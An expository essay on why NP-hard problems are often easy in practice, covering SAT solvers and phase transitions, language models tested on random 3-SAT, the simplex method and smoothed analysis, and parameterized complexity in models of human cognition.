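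Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that random formulas can be hard with the right distribution and ratio of clauses to variables. Their backtracking program needed the most work at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Hayes plotted the same pattern for formulas with 10 to 50 variables, using 300 formulas for each point. With 50 variables, almost every formula was satisfiable at 200 clauses and hardly any were at 250. Search effort peaked in between, and the peak rose sharply as the number of variables increased.

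Formulas to the left of the peak have so many solutions that a program can often find one with little searching. To the right, contradictions appear after a few choices, and each one rules out a large part of the search. Near the threshold, a program can fill in most of the variables before it reaches a contradiction, so it detects its mistakes late.

One backtracking program from the mid-1990s needed an average of 3,267 guesses for formulas with 200 variables at a ratio of 4.27, and 57,503 guesses for formulas with 283. The number of guesses doubled with every 20 extra variables, which is far better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments but still exponential. If the trend continued, a formula with 1,000 variables would take around 4 × 10¹⁵ guesses. Averages can also mislead in the easy regions, where other experimenters found rare formulas that took orders of magnitude longer than those in the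 middle of the transition.

### How solvers learn from conflicts

Plain backtracking keeps no record of why a choice failed, so it may repeat the same mistake in many branches of the search. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, summarise. Suppose that a formula contains the clauses

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) and (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d).

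1. The solver sets a to true, makes fifty choices about unrelated variables and then sets b to true.
2. The first clause now forces c to be true, and the second then forces d to be true.
3. The third clause requires d to be false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Only the choices of a and b mattered, so it adds a new clause, (¬a ∨ ¬b), to the formula.
5. It jumps back past the fifty unrelated choices to the point where it had just set a, and the new clause forces b to be false.

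Plain backtracking could have rediscovered the clash between a and b under a vast number of combinations of the other fifty variables, while a clause-learning solver finds it only once. Solvers also restart occasionally while keeping learned clauses, and they tend to branch on variables involved in recent conflicts.

These methods work so well on formulas from chip design, software checking and scheduling that engineers reduce new problems to satisfiability in order to solve them with off-the-shelf solvers. Theorists usually go in the other direction, reducing satisfiability to a new problem to show that the new problem is hard. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* reports that AI researchers now treat satisfiability almost as the standard example of a fast problem, a trend that began largely with the planning program SatPlan in 1992. The essay adds that nobody needs a program guaranteed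 to write a great symphony in polynomial time for every possible commission, and that one that composed as well as solvers handle satisfiability would be more than enough.

### Hidden structure

Industrial formulas describe things that people designed, such as circuits made of modules with limited connections between them. Researchers have tried to identify which features of this structure make the formulas easy to solve, and have studied three in particular.

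A backdoor is a small set of variables such that, once their values are fixed, a simple, fast method can solve the remaining formula. If a formula with 100,000 variables has a known backdoor of 20 variables, a program needs to try at most 2²⁰ settings, about a million, and solve an easy problem for each. A formula has community structure when its variables fall into groups and most clauses contain variables from only one group. Treewidth measures how far a formula's network of variables, linked when they share a clause, is from being a tree. Satisfiability can be solved in time exponential only in the treewidth, so it is fixed-parameter tractable for that parameter.

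*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) gives some evidence for these explanations. It reports that industrial formulas have significantly better community structure than random ones, that this structure correlates with the speed of clause-learning solvers, and that some structured formulas seem to have small backdoors. But it also proves that formulas with good community structure are still NP-hard as a class. Adding many separate blocks of easy clauses to a hard formula, for example, gives a formula that divides neatly into communities but still contains the hard part.

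Backdoors and treewidth also have limits as explanations. A backdoor helps only if the solver finds it or happens to branch on the right variables. A treewidth of 20 guarantees a manageable running time, but at 200 the guarantee is too weak to be useful, even though a solver may still finish in seconds. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* concludes that no single idea accounts for the variety of industrial formulas. So engineers know that solvers often succeed, but they can't reliably tell whether one will succeed on a new kind of formula without running it.

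The fact that real problems have structure gives forecasters a good reason not to infer failure from NP-hardness, but it doesn't show that solvers will succeed on a new kind of problem. We know that solvers work on industrial formulas because people have run them for decades, and a new kind of problem has no such record. In 1971, Cook's theorem would have been a poor reason to predict either that computers could someday check large chip designs or that they never could.

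### Formulas that stay hard

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns resolution, the rule behind clause learning. From (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), resolution derives (A ∨ B). In the example above, combining the second and third clauses removes d. Combining the result with the first clause removes c and leaves (¬a ∨ ¬b), the clause the solver learned. When a clause-learning solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof that ends in the empty clause, a contradiction. So if every resolution proof is long, the solver must take a long time.

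Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that this is normal for random formulas. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, by Beame, Karp and colleagues, explains that for any fixed ratio above the threshold, there is a constant κ > 0 such that almost every random formula needs a resolution proof with at least 2^(κn) steps. This is an average-case result for a stated distribution, and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, but it covers only resolution-based methods.

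The result also shows that formulas to the right of the peak can still be hard. Beame and colleagues found that unsatisfiable formulas get easier gradually as the ratio of clauses to variables, α, rises. Their simple procedure runs in time about 2 to the power of a constant times n/α, so doubling the ratio halves the exponent in this bound. The bound becomes polynomial only at around n²/log n clauses. For 1,000 variables, ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 clauses, compared with some 4,300 at the threshold. Formulas to the right of the peak are easier than those at the peak, but at any fixed ratio their difficulty for resolution still grows exponentially with n.

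Researchers have proved that some random formulas below the threshold are easy to solve. Beame and colleagues note that mathematicians obtained lower bounds on the threshold by showing that, below a certain ratio, a simple search almost always finds a solution in linear time. For 3-SAT, the best lower bound that Díaz and colleagues cite is 3.52. When clauses have more literals, there is a wide gap between the threshold and the ratios at which algorithms provably succeed. For clauses of k literals, Ding and colleagues put the threshold at a ratio of order 2ᵏ, while the best algorithm with a proved guarantee at that time worked only up to order 2ᵏ(ln k)/k. Between these ratios, almost every formula has a solution, but nobody had an efficient method that provably finds one.

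Some small formulas with a simple meaning are also very hard for resolution. One example encodes the claim that 13 pigeons fit into 12 holes with no two sharing a hole. It needs only 156 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and the claim is obviously false because there are more pigeons than holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for this family of formulas grow exponentially. A solver that relies on clause learning alone may already fail to solve a formula of about this size, although a program that could count would refute it immediately.

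### Transitions in easy problems

Like the pigeon formulas, random problems can be hard for one method and easy for another. In XOR-SAT, each constraint specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. Random systems with three variables per constraint switch abruptly from solvable to unsolvable at about 0.92 constraints per variable. Ding and colleagues list XOR-SAT among the few models whose exact threshold mathematicians had already established.

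Near that threshold, random XOR-SAT is very hard for backtracking programs. Unsatisfiable random systems also need exponentially long resolution proofs when their constraints are written as ordinary clauses, four per constraint. But each constraint is a linear equation over GF(2), so Gaussian elimination solves the system, just as it finds a rule that fits Hirahara's masked secrets. For 1,000 variables, this takes about n³ = 10⁹ elementary steps, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

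So neither a sharp transition nor an exponential lower bound for resolution proves that a problem is hard. Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that problems in P have no transition, or have one only at a bounded size. XOR-SAT is a counterexample, and so is 2-SAT, which has a threshold at exactly one clause per variable.

NP-completeness is no better a guide to typical difficulty. Hayes describes experiments by Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues on random formulas in which a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two. The problem is NP-complete for any p above zero, yet average running time grew polynomially until p reached about 0.4, and exponentially beyond that.

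Despite more than thirty years of trying, nobody has found an equivalent of Gaussian elimination for random 3-SAT near its threshold. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that these formulas are hard for every efficient method. But the evidence concerns randomly generated formulas, which an AI system would not usually encounter when planning a delivery route or checking a program.

### Language models on random 3-SAT

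*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) uses the same transition to test how well language models reason. The study used about 5,000 formulas with at most ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. One version presented each formula as a menu problem, where the task is to choose dishes so that every diner gets something they like or avoids something they dislike. The model had to find a solution or report that none existed.

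GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios but fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. Its written reasoning looked like a tree search with backtracking. NP-hardness can't explain the other models' failures, because ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, few enough to check by hand.

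Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models on larger formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five ratios between 3.5 and 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula, so they were nearly always right at a ratio of 3.5 and nearly always wrong at ratios of 5 and above. Only GPT-5's answers followed the right general trend, though they shifted towards "unsatisfiable" at a higher ratio and more gradually than they should have.

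Zhang and colleagues also tested models on pairs of formulas. Each pair had an unsatisfiable formula and a version made satisfiable by a small edit, such as negating one literal. A model scored only if it classified both correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and guessing at random scores 25% on average. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables. With 50, it got 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished before timing out. It still did well on 2-SAT with 50 variables.

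The contrast between 2-SAT and 3-SAT fits their complexity classes, but 50 variables is far too few for worst-case hardness to be the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues used MiniSat, a standard clause-learning solver, to find the correct answers for all their formulas, including some with 140 variables. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had to carry out the whole search in text within a time limit. Its score is better evidence about how long a chain of reasoning that model could sustain than about what AI can solve. People use a solver for 50-variable formulas, and an AI agent with access to a computer can do the same.

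## Linear programming: bad worst cases that practice does not meet

Clause-learning solvers do well on industrial formulas, and nobody fully understands why. Linear programming has a similar history, but theorists know far more about it. They have constructed inputs on which the standard method takes exponentially long, and they have spent fifty years trying to explain why such inputs almost never come up in everyday use.

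### Walking from corner to corner

A linear program is the problem of making some quantity as large as possible within a set of limits, where the quantity and the limits are all linear. Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cakes a day, for a profit of $30 and $20 a tray. It has oven space for 5 trays, flour for 4 trays of bread and sugar for 3 trays of cakes. Its problem is to

maximise 30x + 20y, subject to x + y ≤ 5, 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

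The plans within the limits form a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3), and at least one corner always gives the best profit. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. From (0, 0) it can move to (4, 0), which earns $120, and then to (4, 1), which earns $140. The next corner, (2, 3), earns only $120, so the method stops. Because the polygon has no dents, a corner with no better neighbour is the best overall.

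With d variables and n limits, the polygon becomes a polyhedron in d dimensions. Several neighbouring corners may then be better than the current one, and a pivot rule decides which to visit next. Fifty variables that each range from 0 to 1 give a polyhedron with 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵, so the simplex method is useful only if it skips nearly all of them.

### The Klee-Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which a simplex method skips none. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, use a version in which the goal is to maximise the last variable, x_d, subject to

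0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and εx_{j−1} ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_{j−1} for each j from 2 to d,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2. The result is a cube with slightly tilted sides. For d = 2 and ε = 1/4, its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). A single edge joins the first to the last, which is the best. But suppose the pivot rule is to change the lowest-numbered variable that brings an improvement. The method then goes the long way round, and x₂ takes the values 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1.

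Adding a third variable doubles the number of corners the method visits. On the bottom of the new cube x₃ = x₂/4, so x₃ rises whenever x₂ does, and the method goes through all four corners as before. It then moves to the top, where x₃ = 1 − x₂/4. There x₃ rises whenever x₂ falls, so the method goes back through the four corners in reverse order. Each further variable doubles the number again, so with d variables the method visits all 2ᵈ corners. For d = 50, at a million steps a second, that takes about 36 years.

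A rule that always took the largest available gain would solve this cube in one step, but theorists have built similar bad cases for almost every major pivot rule.

In practice, the simplex method takes far fewer steps than in the worst case. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) cites reports from the 1960s onwards that the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. An everyday linear program with fifty variables might take about a hundred steps.

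### A slow method for an easy problem

Klee and Minty proved something about one method. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved something about the problem, by showing that a different method, the ellipsoid algorithm, solves every linear program in time polynomial in n, d and L, the number of bits needed to write the program down. The algorithm encloses the region where a solution could lie in an ellipsoid, tests the centre, uses any limit that the centre breaks to discard half of the ellipsoid, and repeats. Linear programming is therefore in P. Anyone who had read the 1972 result as a sign that linear programming was intractable would have been wrong, in the same way that the lower bounds for resolution do not show that XOR-SAT is hard. (An NP-hardness proof is different, because it covers every method, on the assumption that P ≠ NP.)

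Khachiyan's theorem was a poor guide to practice too. Spielman and Teng (2008) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that the ellipsoid algorithm has never been competitive with the simplex method. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method also runs in polynomial time, and its descendants compete with simplex and sometimes beat it. But between 1979 and 1984, practitioners had little reason to use the only method with a polynomial guarantee, and the simplex method they used instead had an exponential worst case.

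### Adding noise to the worst input

In the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians proved that simplex methods are fast on average when the numbers in the linear program are random. This explained little about their speed in practice, since real linear programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng quote Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with "any old matrix".

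Their own proposal, which they first presented in 2001, combines the two kinds of analysis. An adversary picks the worst input it can find, and then a little random noise changes every number in it. The smoothed complexity of a method A is

max over inputs x of size n of E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where T is the running time of A, g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, and E is the average over g. The adversary does not know g in advance. With σ = 0 this is the worst case, and when σ is very large the noise drowns the input and leaves the average case. For small σ, a low smoothed complexity means that slow inputs are isolated: whichever input one starts from, most of the inputs close to it are fast.

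The Klee-Minty cube shows how fragile a bad input can be. With ε = 1/4 and 50 variables, the first step raises x₅₀ by only (1/4)⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, because the effect of x₁ passes through 49 limits, each of which divides it by four. The limits on x₅₀ originally involve only x₄₉ and x₅₀. Adding noise of one part in a million to every coefficient makes them involve x₁ directly, with a coefficient of about 10⁻⁶ and a random sign. That coefficient is vastly larger than the effect the long path relied on.

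Spielman and Teng's general argument is that the simplex method may make hardly any progress going round a flat corner, where the sides that meet are nearly aligned, and that noise makes such corners unlikely. To turn this into a proof, they chose the shadow vertex rule, a pivot rule whose path can be followed in two dimensions. Projecting the polyhedron onto a suitable plane gives a polygon, its shadow, and the method's path follows the shadow's boundary. The number of steps is therefore at most the number of corners the shadow has. The boundary turns through 360 degrees in total, so if every corner turned by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners. Roughly speaking, the proof shows that noise prevents the shadow from having a huge number of very flat corners.

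The resulting theorem is that, for every linear program, the expected running time after noise is polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. The polynomial was enormous. Bach and Huiberts give it as n⁸⁶d⁵⁵σ⁻³⁰, ignoring logarithms and constants, and after two decades of improvements, including two that Huiberts had made with other colleagues, they reduced the number of steps to

σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4).

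Earlier proofs had relied on noise in the data to keep the shadow well behaved. Bach and Huiberts obtained the stronger bound by having the method randomly choose one of the two directions that define the shadow. They also proved that on some inputs with about (4/σ)ᵈ constraints, every simplex method takes at least σ^(−1/2)d^(1/2) steps, up to logarithmic factors, whatever its pivot rule. The stronger bound's dependence on σ is therefore essentially the best possible.

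For a linear program with 100 variables, 200 limits and σ = 10⁻⁴, the original formula gives about 10⁴²⁸ steps and the new one about 600 million, ignoring constants. A practitioner would expect a few hundred. There are only about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose the 100 limits that meet at a corner, so at this size the original theorem was far weaker than the trivial bound from counting corners. It was still a major result because it showed that the growth is polynomial, but neither a polynomial nor an exponential growth rate predicts actual running times.

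### Modelling what solvers do

This explanation doesn't fit real linear programs well, because they don't look as if noise had been added to them. Bach and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most practical linear programs are nonzero, because each limit involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise makes every coefficient nonzero. If the noise is restricted to the coefficients that were already nonzero, the lowest-number rule still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee-Minty cube. The limits on x₅₀ still involve only x₄₉ and x₅₀, and the tilts change only slightly.

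The numbers in real programs also don't behave like noisy measurements. One constraint in PILOT4, a well-known test problem, has arbitrary-looking coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. Changing them independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by an average of 150% of its right-hand side. The coefficients evidently depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. Solver manuals also advise users to enter data as precisely as possible, whereas smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise.

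Bach and colleagues therefore started from the software. They read the source code of two open solvers, HiGHS and Glop, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and they interviewed the commercial developers. Their "by the book" analysis relies on three things they found:

- Solvers accept answers that break a limit by a small tolerance, typically 10⁻⁶.
- Solvers can deliberately add small random amounts to the limits or the costs, because this makes them faster.
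- Manuals tell users to choose units that keep the numbers in a moderate range.

In this model, the randomness comes from the solver and affects only the right-hand sides of the limits, so the zeros among the coefficients stay zero. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method of this kind needs an expected number of steps of at most about

d^(1.5) ln n √(M/τ),

times a slowly growing logarithmic factor and a large constant. Here τ is the tolerance and M is the mean width of the region, its average extent over all directions. M is small when the problem is well scaled, and unlike σ it is something one can measure. On the benchmark collection MIPLIB, most of the problems they could measure were narrower than a unit cube of the same dimension. Problems in an older collection, NETLIB, were often wider. The bound even covers the Klee-Minty cube, which fits inside a unit cube and so has a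 small M.

This is a better explanation than noisy data, but it still doesn't closely describe a real solver. The proof needs exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, while commercial solvers round their numbers and mostly use another rule, steepest edge, that theorists can't yet analyse well. The formula also implies that making the tolerance 100 times smaller could make a solver ten times slower, and Bach and colleagues know of no report of this.

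Engineers trusted the simplex method, as they did satisfiability solvers, because of its track record. They used it for more than fifty years before anyone had a plausible theory of why it worked. Bach and colleagues remark that people applying it to a new kind of problem may still worry that it will do worse there.

### Two results from November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-produced papers that settled the two biggest open questions in the field. One was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which n and d alone limit the number of arithmetic operations. Such an algorithm now exists. Khachiyan's guarantee, by contrast, depends on L. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method may need more arithmetic operations, as well as longer ones, when the input numbers have more digits. Kalai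 (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also reports a polynomial-time method for finding optimal play in zero-sum games that involve chance but no hidden information.

The strongly polynomial algorithm is unlikely to change much in practice soon. Solvers normally store each number in 64 bits, so very long numbers are seldom the obstacle, and existing methods are already fast. To displace them, the new algorithm would have to beat them on ordinary inputs, and a polynomial guarantee doesn't ensure that, as the ellipsoid method showed.

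The second question was how far apart corners can be. The diameter of a polyhedron is the largest number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners. The bakery's polygon has a diameter of 2. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter is never more than n − d, which for the bakery is 3. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter is 1.05(n − d), but that left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the diameter is always bounded by some polynomial in n and d. If this conjecture were false, even a pivot rule that always took the shortest route would need more than polynomially many steps on some inputs.

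An unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof checker Lean verified the disproof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes the disproof. Huiberts concludes that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every input.

Huiberts also thinks the practical relevance is limited. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹, so nobody could write down the corresponding linear program or would need to solve it. Real solvers also do not keep to exact corners, because they perturb the limits and accept small violations. Huiberts, one of the researchers behind the "by the book" analysis, concludes from the disproof that perturbing the limits provably speeds up the simplex method. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is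 Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that polynomially many steps are always enough if a step may also cut through the interior, in any direction that an edge could take if the limits were shifted.

The same batch of papers made linear programming look easier and the textbook simplex method look worse. These results are compatible because the first is about a problem and the second is about a family of methods for solving it.

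### What noise makes learnable

Smoothed analysis can also be applied to learning, where worst-case theorems let an adversary choose the distribution of examples. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (Adam Kalai, Alex Samorodnitsky and Shang-Hua Teng, 2009) considers inputs made of independent bits, each with its own probability of being 1. An adversary sets these probabilities within a moderate range, and noise then shifts each of them slightly. The paper shows how to learn two kinds of rule efficiently in this setting from random examples alone. One is a list of alternatives, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant is unemployed and in debt, or has defaulted before and has no guarantor". The other is a decision tree, which can be learned even when some of the labels are wrong. Earlier efficient methods needed to request labels for inputs that the learner chose.

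A rule with two bits shows why noise helps. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. If both bits are fair coin tosses, neither bit alone carries any information about the label, so a learner that examines one bit at a time finds nothing. If the second bit is instead 1 with probability 0.6, the label is 1 in 60% of cases when the first bit is 0 and in 40% when it is 1, so the learner can tell that the first bit matters. But each additional bit with the same bias multiplies this gap by 0.2, so with 20 bits it is too small to detect.

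The assumption that the bits are independent is a severe one, since neighbouring words and pixels depend heavily on each other. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues dropped it in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024). They left the data alone and changed the standard of success. A learner normally has to do nearly as well as the best rule in some class, which is intractable even for simple classes if the labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways. In their version, the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule does when noise blurs its inputs:

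error of the learner ≤ min over rules f of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y] + ε,

where x is an input, y its label and z Gaussian noise. Imagine that the bank from the first section has thousands of applicants within a dollar of some cut-off, and that a rule classifies them all correctly by placing the cut-off exactly. A little noise ruins this rule's record, so the learner does not have to match it.

With this change, Chandrasekaran and colleagues could efficiently learn many kinds of rules, including those that combine a few linear cut-offs. They assumed that extreme inputs are rare, that the boundary between the two labels is not too crinkled, and that the label depends on only a few directions in the input (weighted sums of its numbers). The running time grows steeply with the number of directions. Hirahara's masked secrets, on which the 2024 theorem about human-like behaviour rests, do not meet the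 condition of few directions, because their labels depend on a large number of bits at once. Whether human behaviour meets it is an empirical question that nobody has answered.

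## Models of human reasoning and the limits that make them tractable

The condition of few directions is an example of a more general idea, that an NP-hard problem can be quick to solve when some feature of the input is small. Cognitive scientists need this idea because many of their models of seeing, deciding and explaining are NP-hard, yet people do these things routinely. The most likely explanation is that the models describe a harder task than the one people face.

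### Confining the cost to a parameter

Suppose a host has 1,000 possible guests and a list of pairs who quarrel. Can the host prevent every quarrel by leaving out at most 10 people? This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 people out of 1,000, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 8 million years.

A branching method is much faster:

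1. Pick any pair who quarrel. At least one of them has to go.
2. Try leaving out the first person and, separately, the second. In each case, cross off all of that person's quarrels.
3. Carry on in the same way until no quarrels remain or ten people have gone.

Each step offers two options and there are at most ten steps in a row, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences to try. At about 1,000 operations each, trying them all takes roughly a million operations, which would run in about a millisecond.

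In *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) uses vertex cover to introduce fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some method solves every instance in at most

f(k) × n^α

steps, where n is the size of the input, α is a constant and f is any function of k alone. For the guest list, k is the number of people left out, f(k) is 2ᵏ and α is 1. The cost still explodes as k grows, and with 50 exclusions the same method could take 36 years. A better method from 2001 needs only about 1.28ᵏ + kn steps, which for 50 exclusions is less than a millisecond, ignoring constants.

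Simple rules can also shrink the input before any branching starts. The host can keep anyone with no quarrels and must exclude anyone who quarrels with more than ten others, because keeping that person would mean excluding all the others. Once the host has applied these rules as often as possible, each person still undecided has at most ten quarrels. Excluding ten people can then settle quarrels with at most 100 others, so if more than 110 people are still undecided, ten exclusions are not enough. The hard part of the problem therefore involves at most 110 people, however long the original list was.

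A small parameter does not always help. Suppose the host wants to spread news by telling 10 guests, chosen so that everyone else knows at least one of them. This problem, called dominating set, also involves choosing 10 people out of 1,000, but it is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of people chosen. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems that plays much the same role as NP. A fixed-parameter method for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], which theorists generally believe is impossible.

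W[1]-hardness suggests that the steep growth in running time cannot be confined to the chosen parameter. Trying every set of k people from n guests takes about nᵏ steps, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but n¹⁰ steps is already infeasible for 1,000 guests. A different parameter may still work, as dominating set is fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree.

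### Why Bayesian reasoning is hard

Many cognitive scientists model reasoning as calculation with probabilities. A doctor who hears a patient cough, for instance, must weigh flu, asthma and smoking as possible causes. A Bayesian network represents the knowledge needed for this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Inference means working out how probable a cause is, given the observed effects. With 100 yes-or-no variables, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

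Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each variable in a logical formula. Each clause has an effect that occurs exactly when the clause is true, and a final effect occurs exactly when all the clauses are true. The final effect has a probability above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for inference would also solve satisfiability.

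Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error below one-half, which is hardly better than a guess. It could then estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the final effect has occurred. The estimate will be above one-half if the variable is true in every solution, and below one-half if it is false in every solution. Otherwise, either value appears in some solution. Setting each variable in turn according to its estimate will therefore produce a solution if there is one.

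Sampling runs into the same difficulty. A program could generate imaginary patients from the network, keep those whose findings match the real patient's, and count how many of them have flu. But if there are 40 independent findings, each present in half of patients, only about one imaginary patient in a trillion will match. Cleverer sampling methods do much better on many networks, but the hardness result implies that none does well on all of them unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

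Exact inference becomes tractable when two features of the network are small, as Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. One is the treewidth of the network, measured after linking any two causes of the same effect. The other is the number of values each variable can take. For n variables with c values each and treewidth w, the cost is roughly n × c^(w+1). With 100 variables and a billion steps a second, this gives:

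| Treewidth | Values per variable | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 400 | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 2 | about 200,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10 | 10¹³ | 2.8 hours |
| 50 | 2 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 years |

A program can avoid listing every combination of values by working locally. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it, the program can pass a table of two numbers from each link to the next.

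### The tractable cognition thesis

The tractable cognition thesis is the claim that human minds compute only tractable functions. Van Rooij developed it in a 2003 dissertation and restated it in a 2008 article, *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*. If the thesis is right, psychologists must revise any intractable model of a human capacity, because people could not be doing what the model describes.

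Earlier versions of the thesis took "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij argued that this could exclude correct models, and proposed fixed-parameter tractability for parameters that are small in practice. If the parameters did not have to be small, the thesis would exclude almost nothing, since every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the length of the whole input. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* illustrates fixed-parameter tractability with the travelling salesman problem, which is almost trivial when the cities lie on a circle and still fairly easy when only a few lie inside it.

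The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that logic-based models of everyday reasoning were untenable, partly because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. But as van Rooij points out, the Bayesian framework they preferred is also intractable.

A dispute about vision shows why it is better to look for the source of the difficulty first. John Tsotsos modelled one step of visual search as choosing a set of pixels that match a target well enough without differing from it too much. The problem is NP-hard, and in 1990 Tsotsos claimed that solving it without prior knowledge of the target takes time exponential in the number of pixels. Kube replied with a method that builds up the best selection one pixel at a time, in about λn² steps for n pixels, where λ is the greatest possible brightness. With 10,000 pixels and brightness values up to 255, that is about 26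 billion steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The problem is hard only if brightness can take astronomically large values, which eyes never have to handle.

Tsotsos's model is what *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) calls an overgeneralisation, meaning that it is right about the inputs people can handle but also covers inputs they can't. Restricting such a model to the inputs people can handle can produce testable predictions. For example, *Theory Before the Test* discusses a model of how an animal plans a route between feeding sites, which is intractable in general but tractable if the animal never considers more than five sites. If that restriction is correct, the animal's performance should break down when there are six.

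The evidence for the thesis is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews studies of how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. It reports several cases that conflict with the polynomial-time version of the thesis but fit the fixed-parameter version. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks that people found harder were not the ones with higher computational complexity.

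### Why approximation alone is no cure

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation is not enough to make Bayesian inference tractable. They are responding to the many Bayesian modellers who accept that exact inference is intractable but hold that brains only approximate it. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the evidence. It is NP-hard to find the best combination, one whose probability is close to the best, or even one with a probability of at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. Finding an explanation with at least a 1% chance of being right is therefore intractable in the worst case.

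This may surprise modellers, because their approximate methods often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the methods do well only on inputs for which approximation is tractable. They advise modellers to identify those inputs, for example by showing that the relevant knowledge forms a network of small treewidth. A model restricted in this way may not need approximation.

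This is a fair criticism of a scientific explanation, since "the brain approximates" does not explain how the brain succeeds. It matters less to engineers, who can use a sampling program that works on their networks without knowing which property of those networks makes it work, as they do with satisfiability solvers. For forecasters, this suggests that restricting the inputs may do more to avoid a hardness result than accepting approximate answers.

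### Running a mind and producing one

People recognise faces, guess each other's motives and reply in conversation within seconds. Brains are physical systems of limited size, so the versions of these tasks that people meet cannot require astronomical resources. A proof that some model of conversation is NP-hard is therefore a poor reason to think machines will be unable to converse.

The argument shows that the tasks are feasible for problems of the size humans handle, which is the size that matters for human-level AI. It does not show that the computation they require grows slowly for larger problems. It also assumes that computers can do what brains do without an exponential slowdown. Van Rooij adopts a widely accepted principle, the invariance thesis, which holds that all reasonable computing machines are equally fast to within a polynomial factor. Quantum computers may be an exception.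 A polynomial factor can still be large enough to delay AI by years, so we cannot infer from the existence of humans how much hardware a machine would need.

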